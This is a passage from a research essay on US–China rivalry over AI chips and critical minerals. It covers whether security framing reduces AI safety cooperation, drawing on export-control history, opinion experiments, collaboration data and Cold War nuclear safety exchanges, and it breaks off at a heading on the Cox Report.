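Yıldız counts subsidies on both sides as extraordinary measures because they go beyond normal market conditions. That is a low bar, since governments subsidize many industries without claiming that survival is at stake. The American subsidies came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $54.2 billion and passed through Congress like any other law. Yıldız also does not test whether an audience accepted what leaders said, so the article is good evidence of securitizing moves but much weaker evidence that they succeeded.

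Two other accounts describe how American language changed. Yoo (2022), in *Emergence of Indo-Pacific Digital Economic Order*, argues that Washington went from treating China as a risk in the digital economy to treating it as a threat, then drew its allies and partners into the same view. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, describes a similar change in arguments about compute. Researchers first wanted to restrict computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI, and the concern narrowed to China only later. If that is right, the same policy idea has been justified under both framings, which would make it a useful case for distinguishing their effects.

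In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxiety about China's technology, concern for the regime's security and tension with other great powers all encourage this language. Zeng warns that it could make Chinese AI more inward-looking and nationalist, and so harm the industry it is supposed to build.

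Zeng's later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), identifies the regime itself as what Beijing sought to protect. The American chatbot's success made Beijing worry about ideological control as well as falling behind, so it regulated generative AI while promoting Chinese versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, then caused similar anxiety in Washington.

A campaign to make provincial officials and engineers work harder does not require cutting ties with foreign researchers. On this evidence, China could use security language about AI without affecting contact with Americans, at least until the inward turn that Zeng fears.

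### The American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts, and equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The referent object was "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the threat was China's use of computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The bureau quoted an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but it did not claim that American survival was at stake.

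The measures were more unusual than the language used to describe them. The bureau avoided a procedure that would have required public comment first, citing an "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". The equipment restrictions took effect the same day, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. The bureau also relaxed a usual safeguard for American citizens and companies. Existing controls on helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied to them only if they knew they were contributing to a prohibited use. The bureau argued that military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industries, made such uses hard to identify. It therefore required them to get a licence to support the most advanced chipmaking in China, even when nobody could tell what the chips were for.

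The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the package as "a series of targeted updates". Its legal basis was an export-control law that Congress had passed in 2018, and the bureau issued a temporary licence to limit disruption to manufacturers. Outside government, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) used more dramatic wording, beginning an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* by saying that the United States "dropped an economic bomb on China".

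Officials used somewhat sharper words a year later. Domino Theory's *Semiconductor Sanctions* counts 11 uses of "national security" in the bureau's document on the October 2023 update. In that document, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the controls "confront the threats to our national security" posed by military-civil fusion. Her statement describes a threat from a named opponent, but the danger is still a stronger Chinese military.

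The controls expanded faster than the language used to describe them changed. In December 2024 Washington added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Biden administration also drew up the AI Diffusion Framework to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted chips anywhere in the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. In April 2025 Washington banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to run trained AI models while complying with the earlier rules.

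The Cairo Review objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its army. The bureau in effect answers that military-civil fusion makes this distinction unreliable. But the military case for the controls was never the only one. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a step ahead in technology was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A government with that aim would restrict chips even if it did not believe its survival was in danger, as the relative-gains account predicts.

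### China's mineral controls

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and for germanium, another metal used in chipmaking. The commerce ministry justified the licences on grounds of national security and interests, the standard wording in Chinese export-control law. In December 2024, the same month the United States added 140 entities to its Entity List, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Yıldız interprets the restrictions as a response to American sanctions, aimed at the part of the supply chain where China is strongest.

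Several of the five elements of securitization are present here: the ministry had authority, invoked security and imposed unusual measures. But it did not present an existential threat, because it did not argue that China would be in mortal danger if it kept selling gallium. Byrappa and colleagues quote Xi's 2019 description of rare earths as "an important strategic resource". This describes an asset, and Beijing later used rare earths as one. Byrappa and colleagues find that the rare-earth controls of April and October 2025 allowed China to put pressure on Washington and extract compromises on tariffs.

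Securitization theory predicts that rivals will respond to each other in kind. The timing of these controls fits that prediction, but the wording fits it less well. Beijing's legal justification stayed formulaic even as its measures became much harsher, while Washington spoke of a threat to the free world.

### Pax Silica and remote access to chips

The US government's main diplomatic response was Pax Silica, a supply-chain alliance it announced in December 2025. Byrappa and colleagues list 12 members, including Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They interpret the alliance as an attempt to build an AI supply chain without China. They call control over sources of rare earths "an existential issue" and write that Trump regards the strategy as existential.

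Those words are Byrappa and colleagues' own. They attribute a milder claim to the declaration itself, that AI cannot keep growing without secure access to raw materials. The declaration does not name China or any other adversary and makes no claim about survival, so it is hardly a securitizing move. Its reception was also mixed. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control the most advanced chipmaking and lithography, take part without having signed, and no official source explains how taking part differs from signing. The Clean Network, a 2020 American scheme openly aimed at Chinese telecoms companies such as Huawei, had attracted more than 60 countries. Naming the opponent evidently did not deter them, although the two schemes had different requirements.

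The newest American control covers the use of chips rather than their shipment. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, as The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, Washington has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Agencies use interim final rules to put measures into force before addressing public comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used one in October 2022. The choice suggests that the government considers the matter urgent, but urgency is only one part of a claim that survival is at stake.

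Limits on remote access are harder to justify on military grounds than limits on chip exports. When the same issue arose with the Diffusion Framework, The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese firms with military connections would consider sending sensitive data to overseas cloud services, and argued that no government would allow it. If so, the remote-access rule mainly affects commercial AI developers, and competition to build the best models would explain it better than fear of Chinese weapons.

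### Security controls as bargaining items

Both governments have traded controls for tariff cuts or a share of sales. A government should be reluctant to do that if it believes the control protects the nation's survival.

In the truce of late 2025, Beijing paused its October rare-earth rules, and in return the White House suspended for a year a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On the day of the deal, a New York Times article that Byrappa and colleagues cite reported that American national security controls now appeared open to negotiation. China's pause has continued past its first year, but the current extension lasts only two months, so Beijing could soon use the rules as pressure again.

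US policy on chips has changed in a similar way. Four months after banning the H20, the Trump administration agreed to license its sale to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. Officials argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is also a security argument, but it supports the opposite of the policy adopted in October 2022.

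Xi's warnings about dependence suggest that Beijing saw the same possibility. *US China tech restrictions* (2026), an unsigned tracker, reports that on 27 September 2026 Beijing was weighing whether to let ByteDance and Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips. If the tracker is right, Washington's permission was no longer enough for a sale to go ahead.

These trades are strong evidence that neither government treats every control as vital. They are weaker evidence that neither takes the danger seriously, because a government might give up something important to recover something it needs more urgently, and in 2025 American manufacturers needed magnets. The concessions were also partial. The remote-access rule took effect ten days after Beijing extended its pause, so the truce did not stop Washington from adding restrictions.

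### How far each supply chain is securitized

Each government describes one part of the supply chain that it controls and another that it lacks, and the five elements differ between these two parts.

| Government and input | Danger named | Survival language | Measures | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, on Chinese minerals | China cutting off supplies | Close to it, in officials' speeches | Tariff threats, negotiations, Pax Silica | Partial, with a court limiting emergency tariffs |
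| United States, on advanced chips | China's military use of computing | Absent from the main explanations | Licences, Entity List, limits on American support | Firm in law, reluctant among some allies |
| China, on foreign chips | Dependence on others | Close to it, in Xi's speeches | Subsidies and self-sufficiency targets | Not measured |
| China, on its own minerals | None beyond national security in general | Absent from the legal grounds | Licences and bans, some now suspended | Not measured |

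None of the four cases is securitized in the strict sense. American concern about Chinese minerals comes closest in its language, but the United States has responded mostly by negotiating. China's head of state has backed the concern about foreign chips, but China has responded mainly with industrial policy.

American policy on advanced chips is the most restrictive of the four and uses by far the plainest language. It works through licences and lists under a statute, and officials can extend it without justifying each extension to the public. Yıldız records that two American allies, Japan and the Netherlands, agreed to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, while The Cairo Review says that Washington dragged both into the dispute against their will.

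Of these measures, the American chip rules are the most likely to stop an engineer from working with Chinese colleagues, because they cover technical knowledge and personal support as well as goods. But the officials who wrote them used very little survival language, so if the rules do reduce contact, that language is not the obvious cause. This makes it harder to tell whether framing affects safety work.

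## Measured effects on public opinion and scientific collaboration

American officials justified their strictest chip rules in plain administrative language, so official texts alone are not enough to determine whether talk of national survival reduces cooperation. Experiments and records of joint papers measure this more directly. The experiments mostly test how the public responds to different wording. The publication records cover what scientists do, but nobody assigned those scientists to different framings.

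### American opinion on an AI arms race

The experiment that bears most directly on AI is an old one. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) published almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 each read one further message:

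- Nationalism: some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- War risks: the two countries might deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. The businessman Elon Musk warned that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
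- Common humanity: the same warning about military AI, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could be made to serve "the good of the world".

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint laboratory work or common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

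| Message | Agreed with cooperation | Disagreed with cooperation | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed with more military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.5% | 15.7% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Nationalism | 45.9% | 18.5% | 47.8% | 17.0% |
| War risks | 50.3% | 15.7% | 46.1% | 19.8% |
| Common humanity | 51.2% | 15.2% | 49.7% | 12.9% |

Support for cooperation was 2.6 points lower among people who read the nationalist message than among those in the control group. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of up to six points, so the difference is not good evidence of an effect. Even the gap between the nationalist and common-humanity groups is within that range.

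*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Centre for the Governance of AI chapter that interprets these results, concludes that the messages did little to change people's preferences. The exception was the war-risks message, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. That figure appears to refer to the average score on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, since the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The common-humanity message contained the same warning word for word but had no such effect, so the result may have been due to the Musk quotation or to chance.

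This experiment comes close to testing Sears's contrast between protecting the nation and protecting humanity, and the choice between them made little difference to support for cooperation. But all four groups, including the control group, first read a paragraph about the arms race. Because every group saw some version of the race framing, the comparison could not detect whether that framing made people warier of China.

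Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperating with China and wanting more military AI. Among those who supported cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more military AI, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. Asked separately where the two countries could cooperate, respondents gave the highest average likelihood, 48 per cent, to making AI safe and aligned with human values.

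Threat messages do affect some opinions. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment in which political scientists showed Americans real warnings about China and randomly varied which party's politicians the warnings came from. Support for an assertive foreign policy rose among both Democrats and Republicans, whichever party issued the warnings. Such a policy could still include safety talks, however, and the respondents in the earlier survey who wanted both weapons and cooperation would presumably accept that.

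*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a much smaller test that concerns AI directly. In it, 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. About half of them first had to imagine being the American president and hearing of a Chinese AI breakthrough. With about 21 people in each group, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance, and the test measured expectations of cooperation rather than support for it.

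Ordinary polls cannot show what effect a framing has, but some present the race argument to respondents directly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, asked Americans about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons after presenting arguments on both sides, including that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Seventy-four per cent supported the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties.

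Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent consider this extremely or very important; 54 per cent of Republicans do, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* adds that people who know more about AI care more about leading. If the same is true of officials, those who decide on safety exchanges may care more about leading than the average voter does.

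The wording of the alternatives in a poll can matter more than any of the messages in the 2019 experiment. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 57 per cent supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. A question that offers only "beat China" or "trust China" may therefore understate support for a limited exchange with safeguards.

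### Fear and the choice of remedy

Securitization theory depends on an audience's acceptance but largely leaves out what that audience feels. In *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, McGillen (2021) used four experiments to test the role of fear in how serious people perceived a threat to be and how far they supported the security response.

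Messages worked best when they first aroused fear and then reduced it. People who were frightened but not calmed enough reacted more defensively and were less persuaded. The experiments compared messages with high and low "efficacy", persuasion researchers' term for how effective a proposed remedy seems against the danger.

Contrary to McGillen's expectations, existential fear had no effect. The concept comes from terror management theory, a psychological theory about how people cope with knowing they will die, so the result is not a direct test of whether a minister gains support by saying the nation's survival is at stake.

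If McGillen is right, a frightening speech about AI needs a believable remedy. An export control is convenient because a government can impose it alone and at once. A joint testing agreement might calm people just as well, but only if they believed the other side would keep it, which is harder when the speaker has just described that side as an enemy.

Fear of a rival can also make people want more contact with it. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, surveyed Americans in late 2021 about the tariffs Trump had imposed on China from 2018. People who worried about war with China, or who thought a new Cold War had begun, were more likely to say they had turned against the tariffs. Bulman attributes this to their seeing trade as a way to prevent war. When he showed some respondents a short statement of that theory, their support for the tariffs fell, except among those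 worried about security, who seemed to believe it already.

American public opinion during the Cold War is a precedent. Bulman notes that most Americans favoured more trade with the Soviet Union as early as 1955, and that by the 1970s supporters outnumbered opponents by six to one. The public was consistently more enthusiastic about this trade than its leaders were.

These findings count against one step in the pessimistic argument, that the public punishes anyone who deals with the rival. They are weaker evidence than an experiment on fear would provide, because Bulman measured people's worries rather than assigning them at random, and worried people may differ from others in ways he did not record. The evidence of changing views also comes from an unrepresentative online sample, whose members had to recall their views from almost four years earlier.

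### Chinese opinion after American restrictions

The experiments closest to a supply-chain dispute took place in China. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three surveys of about 3,000 internet users each. They ran the first in April 2019, during a truce in the trade war; the second a few months later, after Trump had raised tariffs again and Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List; and the third in 2021, under Biden.

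Each time, some respondents read a short reminder that the United States had raised its trade barriers. They then rated whether China should raise or lower its own barriers on a scale from zero to ten, where higher numbers meant more open trade.

| Survey | Wanted higher Chinese barriers, no reminder | Wanted higher Chinese barriers, after a reminder | Change in average support for open trade |
|---|---|---|---|
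| April 2019 | 13% | 26% | about −0.7 |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% | −0.7 |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% | −0.9 |

In the first two surveys, Steinberg and Tan ran a parallel experiment on technology. People who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. The question covered all foreign firms, not only American ones. On trade, too, the wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support. Steinberg and Tan attribute much of the rest to "generalized reciprocity", in which people treated badly by one partner become less willing to cooperate with anyone. If the same holds for AI safety, American chip controls could make the Chinese public less willing to work with British or Singaporean institutes as well.

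The reminders stated policy plainly and did not mention either government's survival. The restriction alone was enough to change people's minds. This fits the prediction that rivals respond in kind, but it suggests that the measures can produce the response without any security language. To find the effect of the language, researchers would have to describe the same chip control to one group as protection against a mortal threat and to another as help for American companies, then ask both about sharing accident reports with the United States. Steinberg and Tan did not make this comparison, and it was not part of any of the American experiments, so none of this work separates the effect of a supply-chain framing from that of general hostility.

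Actual policy may have had a larger effect than the reminders. Among people who read no reminder, average support for open trade fell by about two points between April and the summer of 2019, while the reminders reduced it by less than one point. Other events in those months could have contributed to the fall, and the two surveys questioned different people.

International rules softened the reaction a little. In the second survey, some respondents learned that the United States had raised its barriers and that countries doing the same would violate World Trade Organization rules. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of respondents who learned only about the American barriers, but still lower than the control group's. An existing agreement may therefore protect some cooperation from a dispute.

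Chinese public opinion has some influence on policy even without elections. Steinberg and Tan point out that Beijing asked for the public's views on Trump's tariff threats in 2018 and later cited public support for its retaliation. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reported on a survey of 2,506 people that began in October 2025, around the time of the rare-earth truce. Respondents wanted a balanced trade deal but backed retaliation if Washington imposed new tariffs or export sanctions. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reported that, in the same survey, the public saw the United States as both a threat to China's security and a potential partner. The American surveys also found that people could see a rival as a threat and still want to cooperate with it.

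The American and Chinese publics are nevertheless less supportive of international rules for AI than others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The survey did not test the effect of framing AI development as a race. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the pattern to opinion on trade and the environment, which tends to follow a country's competitive position. The pattern fits the relative-gains account, in which the leading powers have the most to lose by sharing control.

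Across all seven countries, respondents' preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the use of AI that governments guard most closely.

### Games about AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people act in competition, which surveys of stated preferences do not record. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they matched players in pairs for a simulated race. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players did not know how long they had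 to catch up.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. They looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so in the next round rose by roughly 80 per cent, other things being equal. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. Because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, other researchers should test them on new players.

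The game did not involve the United States, China or any claim about survival, yet players matched each other's risks. Competition can evidently produce unsafe behaviour without a security framing. The experiment cannot show whether such a framing would make behaviour less safe, because every pair competed under the same rules. It also left out the main reason for rivals to cooperate, which is that a serious AI accident could harm both sides. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

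Intelligence Rising is a more realistic role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies and can negotiate with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games. It reports that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, but that it was difficult to keep them robust. These findings are facilitators' observations of a game about AI races, and no comparison group played under a different framing.

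Players and survey respondents also lose little if they misjudge a rival. An official who approves an exchange may have to defend it to a legislature, allies and an intelligence service, using information the public does not have. Officials' views may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than others did, although both groups supported international rules equally. Public opinion is better evidence of how much political opposition cooperation would face than of whether a government would cooperate despite it. A refused visa or a cancelled meeting is direct evidence of a decision, though it may not reveal the reason.

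### Joint papers and the scientists who write them

Joint papers are evidence of past cooperation. China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues find that it has kept that position since. In AI research as a whole, American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Still, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

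China therefore remained the leading partner during the trade war that began in 2018 and after Huawei joined the Entity List in 2019. This is evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that hostile policy quickly drives scientists apart. However, a country can stay in first place while the number of joint papers falls. Bucknall and colleagues also left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures stop around when the main chip controls began in October 2022. Since papers take months to write and publish, the figures cannot show how those controls affected joint work.

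Controls can discourage collaboration without forbidding it. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check their partners against sanctions lists and to consult the American list of controlled items. A researcher with a choice of partners may prefer a collaboration that involves less paperwork.

More recent evidence consists of examples. The 2026 China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on AI governance has grown even though the two governments are not coordinating on regulation or standards. In March 2026, for instance, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare rules for the most advanced models. Such meetings show that contact continued after the chip controls tightened, but showing that it grew would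 require a count of meetings or papers.

Larger samples are available only outside AI. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics for failing to disclose ties to China. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China. The survey had no comparison group and took place after the campaign had begun, so it cannot show how much of this fear the prosecutions caused. Hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic may have contributed.

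*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. The study used the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all international research equally, such as a general fall in travel, but not of other changes specific to China, including the broader worsening of US–China relations.

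Both studies concern investigations that could end a career. A speech about chips, or even a licensing rule, may affect a computer scientist much less. The investigations also focused on secrecy and disclosure rather than supply chains.

Governments can also continue scientific cooperation while narrowing its topics. In December 2024, the same month Washington expanded the Entity List, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years. The new version is limited to basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors. It governs only cooperation between the two governments, so universities and companies can still work together outside it. But the exclusion applies to whole fields regardless of a project's risk, so the agreement supports a harmless exchange about AI accidents no more than it supports joint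 work on a powerful model.

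## Nuclear safety exchanges between rivals

Governments guard nuclear weapons even more closely than AI or semiconductors, yet the United States has sometimes helped rivals make their weapons safer. It has also refused such help, once to a country it was seeking closer ties with. These exchanges go back to the early 1960s, so researchers can follow them through crises and scandals.

An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion would endanger other countries too, so a state with good safety technology has an obvious reason to share it. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why states have only sometimes shared it. Earlier explanations concerned politics, such as the harm a leader could suffer by helping an enemy or the danger of spreading weapons knowledge. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters.

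### Why some safety technology is harder to share

Engineers can build their own version of a rival's simple safety device once they know that it exists and roughly how it works. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, specialists from both countries have to work through problems together, and with warheads those problems lie close to the secrets of weapon design. In Ding's theory, scientists need to trust each other before they can share this knowledge without giving away the secrets. Complex safety technology should therefore pass between rivals only where their specialists already have working contacts.

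Ding used archives and 20 interviews to study four cases in which the United States had technology that another nuclear power lacked. They fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Few working contacts | Established working contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technology | Shared: Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Sharing expected, but no case |
| Complex technology | Withheld: China, 1990–99; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Shared: Russia, 1994–2007 |

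The theory competes with securitization because it can explain a refusal without reference to how officials talked. But Russia is the only case in which complex technology was transferred, so anything else unusual about Russia in those years might explain the result. The United States was also the supplier in every case, so the cases are a poor guide to exchanges between equals, such as the mutual inspections that Argentina and Brazil adopted.

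### Coded locks for Soviet warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States was keeping warheads on the territory of its European allies. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders. The principle is simple enough to explain in a speech, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks and other American safeguards in a public address in Michigan.

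This was one of the worst periods of the Cold War. The Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis came two months before McNaughton spoke. Each government was presenting the other as a mortal danger. The exchange still went ahead, although the pessimistic version of securitization theory predicts that even harmless exchanges will stop under those conditions. The Cuban crisis may have helped, since it made an accidental war easier to imagine.

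Analyses such as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) now cite the locks as a precedent for AI, but the exchange required very little of anyone. Nobody had to visit a laboratory or accept an inspection, and there was no continuing programme for a hostile legislator to cancel.

### Warhead safety with Russia

The exchange with Russia was far more demanding. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how it began. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He first visited Russia's weapons institutes in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. The American government feared that Russia, nearly bankrupt, would lose control of its warheads, nuclear materials and experts, and it paid for work to prevent this. The scientists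 began with basic research, which Hecker found could lead to work on more sensitive subjects.

In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their specialists trade unclassified information about protecting warheads from accident and theft. The exchange lasted until 2007, continuing through the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia over Russian objections.

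Contacts came before complex technology, as Ding's theory predicts. But an explanation based on framing fits the history equally well. US officials feared Russian weakness, including poorly guarded material and unpaid scientists, which is risk framing rather than threat framing. The two sides were also nearly equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither stood to gain much on the other. Because all of these conditions were favourable at once, it is impossible to tell from the Russian case which of them mattered.

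### How the Chinese programme began

American weapons scientists met their Chinese counterparts before they met the Russians. In July 1978 a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos. Few people, even in China, knew that one of its members, the Fudan University physicist Yang Fujia, had close ties to China's nuclear weapons programme. Over the next 15 years or so, Yang arranged most of the contacts between the two countries' weapons establishments.

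In 1982 he got Harold Agnew, who had led Los Alamos two directors before Hecker, into the Lop Nur test site in north-west China. According to Hecker, no other Westerner had been there. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. He also brought back a request for help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and Agnew thought them very short-sighted.

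Hostile framing does not easily explain that refusal, because Washington then saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The refusal also fits Ding's argument a little awkwardly, since the Americans had told the Soviets about the same kind of device with far less contact. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese wanted a later, more complicated version, because the basic idea had been public for 20 years.

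The contacts survived one serious crisis. After the Chinese army suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, Los Alamos scientists postponed a trip to Lop Nur, but they went a year later. Both countries collected information during these exchanges. Only two of the five visitors on that trip were weapons scientists. The other three worked on foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew it. Pan notes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that what such visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese warheads.

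Hecker made his first visits in 1994 because he was worried about how China guarded its nuclear materials. At one civilian institute, he found security practices that were lax or non-existent. His team also concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any single point would not set off a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists were candid on many subjects and said they wanted to collaborate on warhead safety, but they did not mention that China was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur the week of his October visit.

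### Six agencies and a shorter list

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. His letter suggested limiting the exchanges to arms control and non-proliferation at first and adding other topics case by case, according to Nancy Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three laboratories involved.

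Hecker had hoped for broader exchanges. His Chinese hosts had listed eight possible subjects, including lasers, computational physics and the study of materials under shock. He recommended including warhead safety and starting with basic science, as he had in Russia, because it builds trust. The State Department kept to a narrower list. A group of officials from six agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, reviewed the exchanges. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help for the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

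After the Energy Department brought in more of its laboratories and the Chinese brought in civilian institutes, Hecker's staff lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons researchers. The Chinese also set limits. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined to analyse earthquake-like signals from mines with the Americans, because the data might have revealed how powerful its past tests had been. As of June 1998, it still had no permission to take part in any joint work.

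The exchange narrowed without any public accusation, as security officials gained control of it through ordinary committee work. This bears out Wæver's warning that governments can take security measures without first declaring a threat to survival.

Even so, the programme produced results. In August 1997, 18 scientists travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy's base in Sichuan to a workshop on nuclear export controls in Beijing. They heard how American laboratories help officials review licence applications and decide which goods to control. China's cabinet issued new nuclear export rules the same week, and an academy representative said of the academy's experts that "the government has to listen to us". The American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. Pan points out that in the 1990s, under American pressure and with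 American technical help, China built the export-control system it now uses to threaten rare-earth restrictions.

The most important event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body near Beijing. It was meant to show Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and counting nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The two sides were already discussing next steps, including installing a similar system at a working nuclear site and tracking shipments of material remotely.

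### The Cox Report

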